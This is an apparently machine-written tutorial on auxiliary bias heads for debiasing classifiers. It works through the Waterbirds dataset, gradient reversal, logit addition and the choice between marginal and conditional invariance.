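# Training a classifier to ignore a known spurious feature with an auxiliary bias head

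## What a bias head is and what it is for

A bias head is a small auxiliary module attached to a classifier during training to keep it from relying on one input feature already known to be spurious. That feature correlates with the correct label in the training data, but the correlation will fail once the classifier is in use, or should not affect its predictions there. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) mentions a medical case in which neural networks for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals instead of signs of the disease. After training, engineers normally discard the head and deploy the classifier alone.

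### The waterbird photographs

The main example in this section is the Waterbirds dataset. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced it to study classifiers that rely on the background of a photograph. Each image shows a bird cut out of its original photograph and pasted onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify the bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or a landbird (all other species). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

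| Training photographs | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The four counts come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). That paper lists the groups in an order that would make the 56 photographs landbirds on water. The table labels them waterbirds on land, following Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset.

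The background here is the known spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but should not influence the classifier's prediction. The bird supplies the core features, which are relevant to the label wherever the model is used. A gull over the sea is a bias-aligned example because the background points to the right label, while a gull in a bamboo forest is bias-conflicting because the background points to the wrong one. The training set holds 4,555 aligned photographs and 240 conflicting ones.

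### Notation

Write $x$ for a photograph, $y$ for its label and $b$ for its background. A neural classifier works in two stages. An encoder turns $x$ into a vector $h$, the representation, and a head then turns $h$ into logits $z$, one score per class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss compares those with the true label:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y .$$

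The loss is zero when the network gives the right class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The encoder and the head that predicts $y$ make up the main classifier, the only part kept after training. The bias head is an extra module that predicts either $b$ itself or $y$ from $b$, depending on the method. If it predicts $y$ using only the spurious feature, it is a bias-only model.

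### Why average loss rewards the shortcut

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network to lower the mean of $L$ over all training examples. The calculation does not use $b$. A classifier that uses only the background, and gives a probability of 0.95 to the kind of bird that matches it, has a loss of about 0.05 on every aligned photograph and 3.0 on every conflicting one. Because conflicting photographs are so rare, its mean loss is 0.20. Guessing at even odds would give a loss of 0.69, so the classifier already does well by the measure that training uses, even though it ignores the bird entirely.

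The derivative of the loss with respect to the right class's logit is $p_y - 1$, so each example pushes on the network in proportion to how far $p_y$ falls short of 1. Suppose that both features are equally easy to read off the picture, that each takes the value +1 (waterbird, water) or −1 (landbird, land), and that the log-odds of "waterbird" are a weighted sum of the two. Before training, $p_y$ is 0.5 everywhere. The average push on the bird's weight is then 0.5, since the bird always points to the right class. The background matches the class in 95% of examples, so the average push on its weight is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45, nine-tenths of the push on the bird's. If the background is at all easier to extract, the network will learn it first. If the background's weight alone then grows until the matching class gets 0.95, the average push on the bird's weight falls to 0.95 × 0.05 +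 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, about a fifth of its initial value.

Ye and colleagues state the same condition in words, saying that ERM favours the spurious feature when it is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn than the core feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) supports this with a theoretical analysis in which networks learn spurious features earlier than core ones. The Waterbirds results are consistent with this. After one pass through the training data, Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network had an average test accuracy of 93.8% but only 6.7% accuracy in its worst group. Backgrounds may not fully explain the 6.7%, though, because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set and a network this early in training may simply favour the more common class.

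### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and spurious feature. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups, the cells of the table above. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% in its worst group.

To measure the rare groups properly, Sagawa and colleagues divided each class in the test set equally between water and land. They then computed average accuracy by weighting the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training set. Their ordinary network, a pretrained ResNet-50 that they trained for 300 epochs, reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. It classified every training photograph correctly, including the 240 conflicting ones, but its fit to those 240 did not carry over to new pictures of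 the same kind.

Those figures are from 2019, and later papers report higher worst-group accuracy for ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.8% on their own version of the data, and a table in *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists 72.6%, with the same 97.3% average as in 2019. A method that reaches 85% in the worst group is twenty-five points better than the 2019 baseline but only about twelve points better than the newer ones, so it helps to check a paper's own baseline before judging the improvement it claims.

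### Acting during training

The toolkit paper *AI Fairness 360* (2018) sorts methods for reducing bias by what the engineer is allowed to change. Pre-processing changes the training data. In the bird example, one could discard aligned photographs until the backgrounds balance. In-processing changes the learning procedure, and post-processing changes only the finished model's predictions. A bias head is an in-processing method. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which proposes standard information sheets for such methods, counts auxiliary modules as in-processing, along with changes to the loss function.

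*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness but is tied to particular model architectures. Bias heads have similar constraints, since they need access to the training loop and the gradients, and somebody has to supply $b$, or a model of it, for the training examples. The advantage in accuracy and fairness may not hold in general. Kirichenko and colleagues took normally trained networks, refitted only the last layer on a small set in which background and label were unrelated, and matched or beat the leading methods of 2022 on the standard benchmarks. However, their method needs that small balanced set, which not every project can get.

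### Three ways to use the head

One way is to make the head an adversary. The head is trained to predict the spurious feature from $h$, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. The pattern comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), which aimed to make a classifier trained on one source of data work on another. A second classifier predicted which source an input came from, and gradient reversal (flipping the sign of that classifier's gradient on the way back to the encoder) was used to make the representation useless for this prediction. The source classifier was used only in training, and the label predictor was kept for test time. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker, 2018) applied a closely related method to known biases. In its photographs of film actors, the women were younger than the men, and an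 ordinary age classifier underestimated women's ages and overestimated men's. The bias head was trained to predict gender from the representation, while the encoder was trained to make the head assign equal probability to every answer. In the bird classifier, the head would predict water or land.

Another approach is to project the head's output out of the prediction. In *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) gave an image classifier a side branch that could detect texture but very little about the object. During training, their method, HEX, took the joint output of both branches, subtracted the part that a linear function of the texture branch's output could predict, and computed the loss on the remainder. At test time, they replaced the texture branch's output with zeros. They also tried keeping the branch at test time,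 although the head is usually dropped. This performed about the same on their synthetic data, so they chose to use zeros, which was faster.

The remaining way is to add the head's logits to those of the main classifier before computing the loss. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first trained a bias-only model, then trained the main classifier in combination with it. The simplest combination was a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities. In one task, answering questions about images, the bias-only model was given the question type but not the image, and learned which answers are common for each type. Because the bias-only model already accounts for this pattern, the main classifier gains nothing by learning it too. Only the main classifier is used at test time.

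In the bird example, suppose a bias-only model supplies the 0.95 and the main classifier's logits start at zero. The push on the main classifier's background weight is then 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0, and the push on its bird weight is 0.095. These values are the same as for the ordinary network that had already learned the background, but the reliance on the background is now in a module that nobody will deploy.

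Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *MAVias*, train both parts together and sum their logits, $z = z_{\text{main}} + z_{\text{tag}}$, where $z_{\text{tag}}$ comes from a description of the irrelevant things in the image. They explain that on a strongly bias-aligned image, $z_{\text{tag}}$ already favours the right class, so the example produces only a small gradient. The symbol $b$ has different meanings in these papers. Clark and colleagues use it for the output of the bias-only predictor, which they call $h$, while in *MAVias* it is an embedding.

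### What the representation contains and what the classifier uses

Adversarial training and logit addition have different goals. Adversarial training aims for a representation $h$ from which no classifier can recover the background. Logit addition removes the reward for using the background in the prediction, but $h$ may still encode water and forest in full. Clark and colleagues chose their approach partly because it does not constrain $h$. The biases that concerned them involve features essential to the task, so a model cannot simply ignore them. For example, a system has to represent the question in order to answer it.

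The distinction matters because networks don't use everything they encode. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested their ordinary bird classifiers on the same birds against plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a network trained without any conflicting photographs went from 38.4% to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The representation already contained the bird features, but the last layer gave the background too much weight. Pretraining on a large image collection may have helped, since it exposed those networks to many objects before they were trained on Waterbirds. But they also found decodable core features in networks without pretraining, using synthetic images that pair an easy digit with a harder picture. The clear exception was the hardest pairing, photographs of cars and trucks, when the digit matched the label in every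 training example.

Later work has mostly kept to this view. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined group DRO, which trains on the loss of the worst group instead of the average, and attributed its gains largely to better weighting in the last layer rather than better core features. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) still assumes that an ordinary network's representation often holds enough core signal for the task, but adds that the signal must be recoverable.

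A classifier can therefore do well in its worst group while its representation still strongly encodes the spurious feature. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, show this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is whether the person is male. A network trained with group DRO reached 86.3% accuracy in the worst group. When they froze its encoder and fitted a new head on the usual skewed data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, barely above the 40.0% they got from an ordinary encoder. Leakage, the accuracy with which a newly trained classifier can recover the spurious feature from the finished representation, was also high, at 92.5%. Deng and colleagues point out that neither result shows that the original head was using the feature.

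For someone who will deploy only that classifier, 86.3% may be all that matters. But anyone who plans to reuse the encoder under new heads has to work on $h$ directly. Deng and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty that pulls together the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour. The new head's worst-group accuracy rose to 64.1% and leakage fell to 72.2%, which still leaves much of the feature readable.

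## Deciding which feature to remove and what kind of independence to require

In the bird photographs, the feature to remove is clearly the background, because the people who built the dataset pasted the backgrounds in themselves. Most projects start with only the observation that a classifier favours, say, long answers or scans from one hospital. The developers then have to work out whether the task needs that feature, how to represent it for a bias head, and what the finished classifier should be independent of.

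### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Researchers use "spurious" in more than one sense. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes two views. In one, no single input feature should predict the label. In the older causal view, a correlation is spurious if it has no direct causal explanation. The difference matters for a word like "not" in natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the sentence pairs for MNLI, a large dataset for this task, often produced a contradiction by negating the first sentence, so "not" predicts "contradiction" more strongly than it should. But "not" also changes what a sentence means, so nobody could do the task without reading it.

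Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe this difference with two probabilities. Write $Y(b)$ for the label an example would have if its feature took the value $b$, and $\neg$ for "some other value". Then

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(\neg b) \neq y \mid b,\, y\big), \qquad \mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(b) = y \mid \neg b,\, \neg y\big).$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example labeled $y$ would lose that label if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would change its label to $y$. A director's name in a film review has a low PN and a low PS, since a positive review of a Spielberg film stays positive if another name replaces his. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant. They call features with a high PN and a low PS, such as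 the word "not", necessary. One can estimate PN by having a language model replace the word and asking people to relabel the result, but Joshi and colleagues think domain knowledge will often be enough to tell which kind a feature is.

Their experiments suggest that irrelevant and necessary features need different goals. They trained a language model only on sentence pairs that share most of their words, with the labels balanced, and tested it on pairs that share few. The model did poorly, especially on entailment, even though word overlap had not predicted the label in training. Pairs with few words in common may require different knowledge. When the groups differed only in whether a sentence ended in "!!", performance hardly varied. It is therefore reasonable to require equal accuracy across groups for an irrelevant feature, but this may not be achievable for a necessary one. Removing word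 overlap from a trained representation also reduced task accuracy sharply.

Clark and colleagues made a similar distinction. They chose logit addition for features that the task needs, and contrasted these with attributes such as gender or ethnicity, which researchers often remove with an adversary.

### Whether the correlation will change

The decision also depends on how the deployment data will differ from the training data. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that if the two have the same distribution, making a representation independent of $b$ either has no effect or does harm. Removing $b$ has an effect only if an ordinary network would have encoded it, and in their idealised setting a network does that only when $b$ helps to predict the label beyond what the core features offer. Removal is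 harmless only when $b$ offers no such help in deployment. These two conditions cannot both hold if the distributions are the same.

A test set split off at random from the training data has the same correlation, so a bias head that works as intended may appear to hurt performance on it. Jones and colleagues use the result to explain why such methods showed no consistent gain on several earlier benchmarks.

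Someone who knows the field has to decide which correlations to remove, because the data alone cannot determine this. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, point out that one can always construct opposing causal accounts that fit the same training set. In one of their medical examples, a disease is more common in one racial group because of unequal access to healthcare, and they treat the link between race and disease as unfair. In other diseases, prevalence differs between populations for known physiological reasons, and a doctor would want the classifier to use that difference.

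### What information about the feature is available

An adversary needs a value of $b$ for the examples it trains on. Sometimes no annotation is needed, because a program can count the words in an answer and hospitals record which machine took a scan. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, describe such labels as typically available at training time. For many features, though, someone would have to annotate them. A proxy may be enough, such as the star rating of a product review for its sentiment, or a short list of negation words for the writer's intention to negate.

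A bias-only model does not need labels for $b$ if a restricted view of the input can be built. For sentence pairs, Clark and colleagues used features of the words that the two sentences share. For one reading task, their bias-only model chose sentences by weighted word statistics, and for another it used a tagger that finds names of people, places and other entities. They did not have to label each example with a value of "relies on matching words", which would have been hard to define. When a restricted view cannot be built, a text description of the irrelevant content can replace it, as in *MAVias*, which generates the descriptions automatically.

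Before building a bias head, it makes sense to check how strongly the input encodes the feature. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to predict patients' age, sex, race or skin type from medical images, across eleven pairings of dataset and attribute. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. Sex was hard to predict from retinal photographs (0.642) but easy from chest X-rays (up to 0.986).

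They then mislabeled a quarter of the positive cases in one group as negative. Ordinary disease classifiers showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the AUC was below 0.9, apparently because they could not tell the groups apart well enough to learn a separate rule for each. In further tests, methods that remove the attribute from the representation improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group when the attribute was easy to read, but made accuracy substantially worse for both groups when it was hard to read. If a classifier trained to find $b$ does only a little better than chance, adding a head that removes $b$ will probably do more harm than good.

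### Marginal and conditional invariance

A representation $h$ has marginal invariance if its distribution is the same for every value of the spurious feature. It has conditional invariance if this holds among examples with the same label:

$$\text{marginal: } P(h \mid b) = P(h), \qquad \text{conditional: } P(h \mid b, y) = P(h \mid y).$$

In the bird example, marginal invariance means that photographs with water and photographs with land have the same distribution of representations. Conditional invariance means that waterbirds on water have the same distribution as waterbirds on land, and landbirds on water the same as landbirds on land. If $h$ has either kind of invariance, so does a prediction $\hat y$ that the head computes from $h$ alone. In the fairness literature, marginal invariance of a prediction is called "demographic parity", and conditional invariance is called "equalized odds".

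Conditional invariance may look like a refinement of marginal invariance, but in general a useful classifier cannot have both. With two classes and a binary $b$, a prediction that is conditionally invariant obeys

$$P(\hat y{=}1 \mid b{=}1) - P(\hat y{=}1 \mid b{=}0) = \big[P(\hat y{=}1 \mid y{=}1) - P(\hat y{=}1 \mid y{=}0)\big]\,\big[P(y{=}1 \mid b{=}1) - P(y{=}1 \mid b{=}0)\big].$$

Marginal invariance makes the left side zero, so one of the brackets on the right must be zero. Either the feature is unrelated to the label, so there was no bias to remove, or the prediction is unrelated to the label, so the classifier is useless.

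### The price of marginal invariance

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) works out how much accuracy is lost by requiring marginal invariance. As an example, we can take 200 bird photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, in which the background matches the bird 90% of the time. Waterbirds then make up 90% of the photographs with water backgrounds and 10% of those with land backgrounds. We also assume that the bird is always clearly visible, so the core features fully determine the label.

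A prediction that is independent of the background has to call the same share of photographs "waterbird" on water as on land. Call that share $q$. On water, 90% of the birds really are waterbirds, so the classifier gets at least $|0.9 - q|$ of those photographs wrong. On land it gets at least $|q - 0.1|$ wrong. Whatever the value of $q$,

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{water}} + \mathrm{err}_{\text{land}} \;\ge\; |0.9 - q| + |q - 0.1| \;\ge\; 0.8 .$$

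Half the photographs have each background, so the overall error rate is at least 0.4 and training accuracy cannot exceed 60%. In general, the two error rates sum to at least the gap between the groups' base rates, $|P(y{=}1 \mid b{=}1) - P(y{=}1 \mid b{=}0)|$. The bound holds for every algorithm and every architecture. A classifier that reaches 60% could look like this:

| Background | Waterbirds | Landbirds | Called "waterbird" | Errors |
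|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 90 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Land | 10 | 90 | 50 | 40 |

The classifier in the table gets all ten waterbirds on land right, but only 50 of the 90 on water. To do this, it has to use the background, so that its errors fall on particular groups of birds. A classifier that used only the bird would be conditionally invariant, so by the product formula above it could be marginally invariant only if its accuracy dropped to 50%. On new photographs with no link between bird and background, the classifier in the table would be right about 78% of the time if its error rates in each group stayed the same, while one that recognised the bird would always be right.

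Overall accuracy can hide this loss when the classes are unequal. In the real Waterbirds training set, 85% of the water photographs and 1.6% of the land photographs show waterbirds, so the error rates on the two backgrounds must sum to at least 0.84. Overall accuracy can still be as high as 78% because land photographs are so common, but always answering "landbird" scores 77%.

An adversary rarely achieves exact independence, and Zhao and Gordon show that partial independence reduces accuracy less. If the classifier says "waterbird" 30 percentage points more often on water than on land, the bound in the worked example falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the maximum accuracy rises to 75%. They also trained an adversary on census records, with income above \$50,000 as the label and gender as the feature. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than \$50,000. As they raised the adversary's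 weight from zero to 50, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions fell from 0.189 to 0.028, and the sum of the groups' error rates rose from 0.275 to 0.360.

The bound explains only part of that rise, because the minimum sum it requires here is at most 0.197, and the network's sum already exceeded that before the adversary was added. Most of the increase came between weights of 5 and 50, where the gap in positive predictions fell only from 0.032 to 0.028. Giving the adversary too much weight can evidently do harm while barely increasing independence.

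Conditional invariance avoids the bound. A perfect classifier has $\hat y = y$, so its prediction cannot vary with the background among examples with the same label. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) proves that the lower bound vanishes when the representations match within each class. *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) builds an adversary on this principle and proves, for a linear model, that the optimal classifier meets the conditional requirement but not the marginal one. Conditional invariance does not guarantee accuracy, though, because a network that gives the same answer to every input also satisfies it.

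### How the data arose

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the right kind of independence depends on how the data were generated, so conditional invariance is not always the better choice. People usually want a robust classifier to give the same answer when only the spurious feature changes. If $x(b)$ is the input as it would have been with the feature set to $b$, then a classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant when $f(x(b)) = f(x(b'))$ for all values $b$ and $b'$. Ordinary datasets do not contain both $x(b)$ and $x(b')$ for the same example, but we can still use them to test whether $f$ has the statistical independence that a counterfactually invariant classifier would have, and which independence that is depends on how the data were generated.

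In anti-causal data, the label produces the input. For example, a film critic forms an opinion, which determines the star rating, and writes a review to express it. Let the spurious feature be the film's genre, and suppose that horror fans give lower ratings than romantic comedy fans. Words like "dull" will then be more common in horror reviews because more of those reviews are negative. A marginal penalty would discourage the classifier from using "dull". Among reviews with the same rating, "dull" should be equally common in both genres, so the right requirement is independence conditional on the rating. The bird photographs are also anti-causal, since the bird and the background together determine what the picture looks like.

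In causal data the input produces the label, as when shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful. Here the spurious feature is the review's sentiment, which might correlate with the votes because of confounding, meaning that a common cause influences both. Perhaps people who buy books write more positive reviews and also vote "helpful" more often. The useful content of a review, such as advice on sizes, is then unrelated to sentiment overall, so marginal invariance is the right requirement. Conditional invariance would be a mistake because content and sentiment are correlated among the reviews with many helpful votes. Negative reviews in that class needed good content to get their votes, while some positive ones got them because book buyers vote "helpful" more often. A conditional penalty would therefore push the classifier away from the content.

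The correlation might also come from selection, meaning that the label and the feature affect which examples enter the dataset. Suppose the website deletes most of the negative reviews that nobody found helpful. The remaining negative reviews will have better content on average, so a marginal penalty would again discourage the classifier from using content. Within each class, however, the deletions did not depend on content, so conditional invariance is the right requirement, provided that sentiment itself does not affect how helpful a review is.

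Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews. They added a penalty for the distance between the distributions of the classifier's outputs at different values of $b$, either overall (marginal) or within each class (conditional). In one test, on anti-causal data with an artificial feature hidden in common words such as "the", changing the feature flipped 1.4% of predictions under the conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also badly reduced accuracy. In another anti-causal test, where the label was whether the product counted as clothing, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

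On the helpfulness votes, which were set up to be causal and confounded, the marginal penalty held up best when the correlation changed. The classifier without a penalty fell below chance once the correlation had reversed far enough. The marginal penalty, which matches this causal structure, somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training set, as expected when a classifier stops using a useful shortcut.

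Veitch and colleagues also tried MNLI, with negation words as the spurious feature. The annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the data are anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, while the marginal one did not improve on ordinary training. This result is compatible with Joshi and colleagues' view that negation is a necessary feature, because the penalty constrained the output and the network could still use "not" to reach it. Requiring $h$ to contain no information about negation within a class would be much more restrictive, because heads usually need more from $h$ than the final answer.

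Later theory supports the conditional requirement for anti-causal data. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) reports that, in this setting, conditional invariance of the predictions is nearly equivalent in practice to an error rate that stays the same when the spurious correlation shifts. The requirement depends on accurate labels, however. Jones and Glocker describe a dataset in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, less accurately in some languages than in others. A classifier that reproduced all of the language model's mistakes would satisfy conditional invariance perfectly, so the labels need to be corrected before the requirement is applied.

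Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that neither independence guarantees the behaviour they started from, in which a prediction stays the same when the feature changes. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independences limits how often a prediction would change if the feature changed. Suppose a classifier labels half the photographs on each background "waterbird". Swapping every background might change none of its answers or reverse all of them. The proportions would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires testing the classifier on altered inputs.

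### A decision procedure

1. Compare the training data with the data in use. If the feature will predict the label equally well in both and the classifier may legitimately use it, train normally. If the labels themselves are biased, correct them before doing anything else.
2. Imagine changing only the feature. If the correct label would often change, the feature is necessary: use logit addition, or constrain the prediction and leave $h$ alone. If the label would stay the same, all three kinds of bias head are open.
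3. Find a source for $b$. With labels or a good proxy, train a quick classifier to predict $b$ from the input, and reconsider removal if it does little better than chance. With only a restricted view of the input, build a bias-only model.
4. For an adversary or a penalty, ask which came first. If the label produced the input, require conditional invariance. If the input produced the label, require marginal invariance when a common cause explains the correlation and conditional invariance when selection does.
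5. Before requiring marginal invariance, calculate the base-rate gap and the accuracy ceiling it implies. If nobody can say how the correlation arose, conditional invariance is the safer guess, because it never rules out a perfect classifier.

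## Training the encoder against an adversarial head

The encoder is trained to keep an adversarial bias head from predicting $b$. Training the head requires examples labeled with $b$, but those examples don't need task labels. For example, Alvi and colleagues used photographs of film actors labeled with age and gender, and trained a head to predict ancestral origin on a separate set of 14,000 faces.

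### The objective and the reversal layer

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the encoder, $\phi$ for those of the main head and $\psi$ for those of the bias head. Let $L_{\text{task}}$ be the cross-entropy loss for the bird and $L_{\text{bias}}$ the cross-entropy loss for the background. In this notation, Ganin and colleagues look for a solution of

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\;\max_{\psi}\;\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta,\phi)\;-\;\lambda\,L_{\text{bias}}(\theta,\psi).$$

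Because of the minus sign, maximising over $\psi$ minimises $L_{\text{bias}}$, so the bias head learns to predict the background as well as it can. Minimising over $\theta$ makes the bird easy to predict and the background hard to predict. The reversal weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second goal counts.

If the bias head were always optimal for the current $h$, the encoder could raise $L_{\text{bias}}$ only up to the entropy of $b$, which is the loss of a head that ignores $h$ and always predicts the overall frequencies. About 26% of the Waterbirds training photographs have water backgrounds, so the maximum there is 0.57. If the bias loss stays well above 0.57, the head is doing worse than a constant guess. It hasn't adapted to the encoder's changes, and its gradient is a poor guide for training the encoder.

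Gradient descent lowers every loss it is given, whereas here the encoder has to raise one of them. Ganin and colleagues solve this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the bias head. The layer has no trainable parameters and follows two rules that no real function could satisfy together:

$$R(h) = h, \qquad \frac{dR}{dh} = -\lambda I .$$

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) puts $\lambda$ inside the layer, as above. The later paper multiplies by −1 in the layer and puts $\lambda$ in front of the bias loss. The encoder receives the same gradient either way, but a small $\lambda$ in front of the loss also slows the head's learning. Ganin and colleagues avoided this in their larger experiments by keeping $\lambda$ at 1 for the head's updates.

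With the layer in place, the program adds the two losses. The later paper's formula for the combined loss has a minus sign instead, which contradicts the paper's own update rules. Anyone who implements the formula as printed will train the head to predict the spurious feature less accurately and the encoder to keep more information about it.

### One training step

1. The encoder turns a batch of photographs into representations $h$.
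2. The main head computes logits for the bird. The reversal layer passes $h$ on unchanged, and the bias head computes logits for the background.
3. The program computes $L_{\text{task}}$ and $L_{\text{bias}}$ and adds them.
4. On the way back, the main head receives $\partial L_{\text{task}}/\partial\phi$ and the bias head receives $\partial L_{\text{bias}}/\partial\psi$, both with their ordinary signs, so each head improves at its own prediction. The reversal layer then multiplies the bias gradient by $-\lambda$, and the encoder receives $\partial L_{\text{task}}/\partial\theta - \lambda\,\partial L_{\text{bias}}/\partial\theta$.
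5. The optimiser updates all three sets of parameters at once.

As an example, take one photograph of a waterbird on water, with a representation of only two numbers, $h = (0.3,\ 1.1)$. The first number tracks the bird and the second tracks the background. The main head adds them, so its log-odds for "waterbird" are 1.4 and its probability is 0.80. The bias head doubles the second number, so its log-odds for "water" are 2.2 and its probability is 0.90. The gradient of each loss with respect to the log-odds is the probability minus 1, which gives

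$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial h} = -0.2\,(1,\,1) = (-0.2,\,-0.2), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{bias}}}{\partial h} = -0.1\,(0,\,2) = (0,\,-0.2).$$

Gradient descent moves $h$ in the direction opposite to the total:

| Reversal weight | Push from the task | Push from the reversed bias loss | Total push on $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (+0.2, +0.2) | (0, −0.1) | (+0.2, +0.1) |
| 2 | (+0.2, +0.2) | (0, −0.4) | (+0.2, −0.2) |

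At a weight of 0.5, the encoder still learns to represent the background more strongly, but half as fast as it would without the adversarial head. At a weight of 2, the background signal shrinks. If one step moved $h$ by the amounts in the bottom row, $h$ would become $(0.5,\ 0.9)$. The main head's log-odds would still be 1.4, but more of that would come from the bird. In this example, the two heads' effects on the background signal cancel at a weight of 1, but the weight at which they cancel depends on the current state of both heads, so the right weight changes during training.

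### Why the training is unstable

Let $q$ be the probability that the bias head gives to the true background. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to lower the head's log-odds for that background, with a gradient proportional to $1-q$. When $q$ is 0.999, this factor is only 0.001, even though the representation reveals the most about the background at that point. Ganin and colleagues mention this saturation as a risk early in training, when two sources of data still look very different.

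The opposite problem appears once the head starts to fail. The head's loss is 0.69 when it gives the true background a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it gives it a probability of 0.01. While the head is fixed, the encoder can therefore raise this loss more by making the head confidently wrong than by making it uncertain. In the example, the encoder could do this by changing the sign of the second number, so that the head mistakes water for land. The background would be just as easy to read as before. After a few updates the head would learn the new sign, the encoder could change it back, and the cycle could repeat without removing any information.

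The adversarial gradient on $h$ also passes through the bias head's weights. If those weights are zero, the encoder receives no adversarial gradient, whatever $h$ contains. The weights may end up at zero because $h$ no longer holds the background, or because the head is too small or too poorly trained to find it, and the bias loss is the same in both cases.

### Rewarding uncertainty instead of error

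Alvi and colleagues rejected gradient reversal because it penalises correct classifications. They instead used a confusion loss, which favours a uniform output from the head. For two backgrounds, the loss is $-\tfrac12\log q-\tfrac12\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability the head assigns to one of them, and it is lowest at $q = 0.5$.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, started from mutual information, which measures how much knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. Since the encoder cannot change how uncertain $b$ is overall, they maximise the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known. In practice the encoder learns to raise the entropy of the head's output, and they add gradient reversal on top. The three losses push on the head's log-odds quite differently:

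| Head's probability for the true background | Gradient reversal | Uniform-output loss | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.20 |

Positive numbers lower the log-odds of the true background and negative numbers raise them. Only the uniform-output loss pushes hard when the head is nearly certain. The uniform-output loss and the entropy term both stop pushing when the true background's probability reaches 0.5 and raise it again if it falls lower, whereas gradient reversal keeps lowering it. But equal probabilities are the wrong target when one value of $b$ is more common. A Waterbirds head with no information should assign "water" a probability of 0.26, and the uniform-output loss would keep pushing the encoder away from that. Alvi and colleagues weighted rare classes more heavily in their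 losses, which moves the output of a head with no information back towards equal probabilities.

For a gender classifier trained only on young women and older men, the method raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 70% to 86%. When the ages were reversed, accuracy rose from 62% to 82%. The gains were smaller when the bias was milder. Removing gender information from an age classifier brought men's and women's predicted ages closer together, but accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.1%.

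When Kim and colleagues tested the uniform-output loss in their own version of the gender experiment, it barely improved accuracy, which rose from 84.4% to 85.6% in one direction and from 69.8% to 69.9% in the other. Their own method reached 86.7% and 74.5%. The two papers used different networks and test sets, so we can't tell from this comparison which estimate is closer to the truth, but the original gains of 16 and 20 points do not occur in every setup.

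Kim and colleagues also compared the losses on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained each network on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on ordinary photographs and on a set of dark dogs and bright cats. A program could extract the colours for the bias head from the pixels, so nobody had to annotate them.

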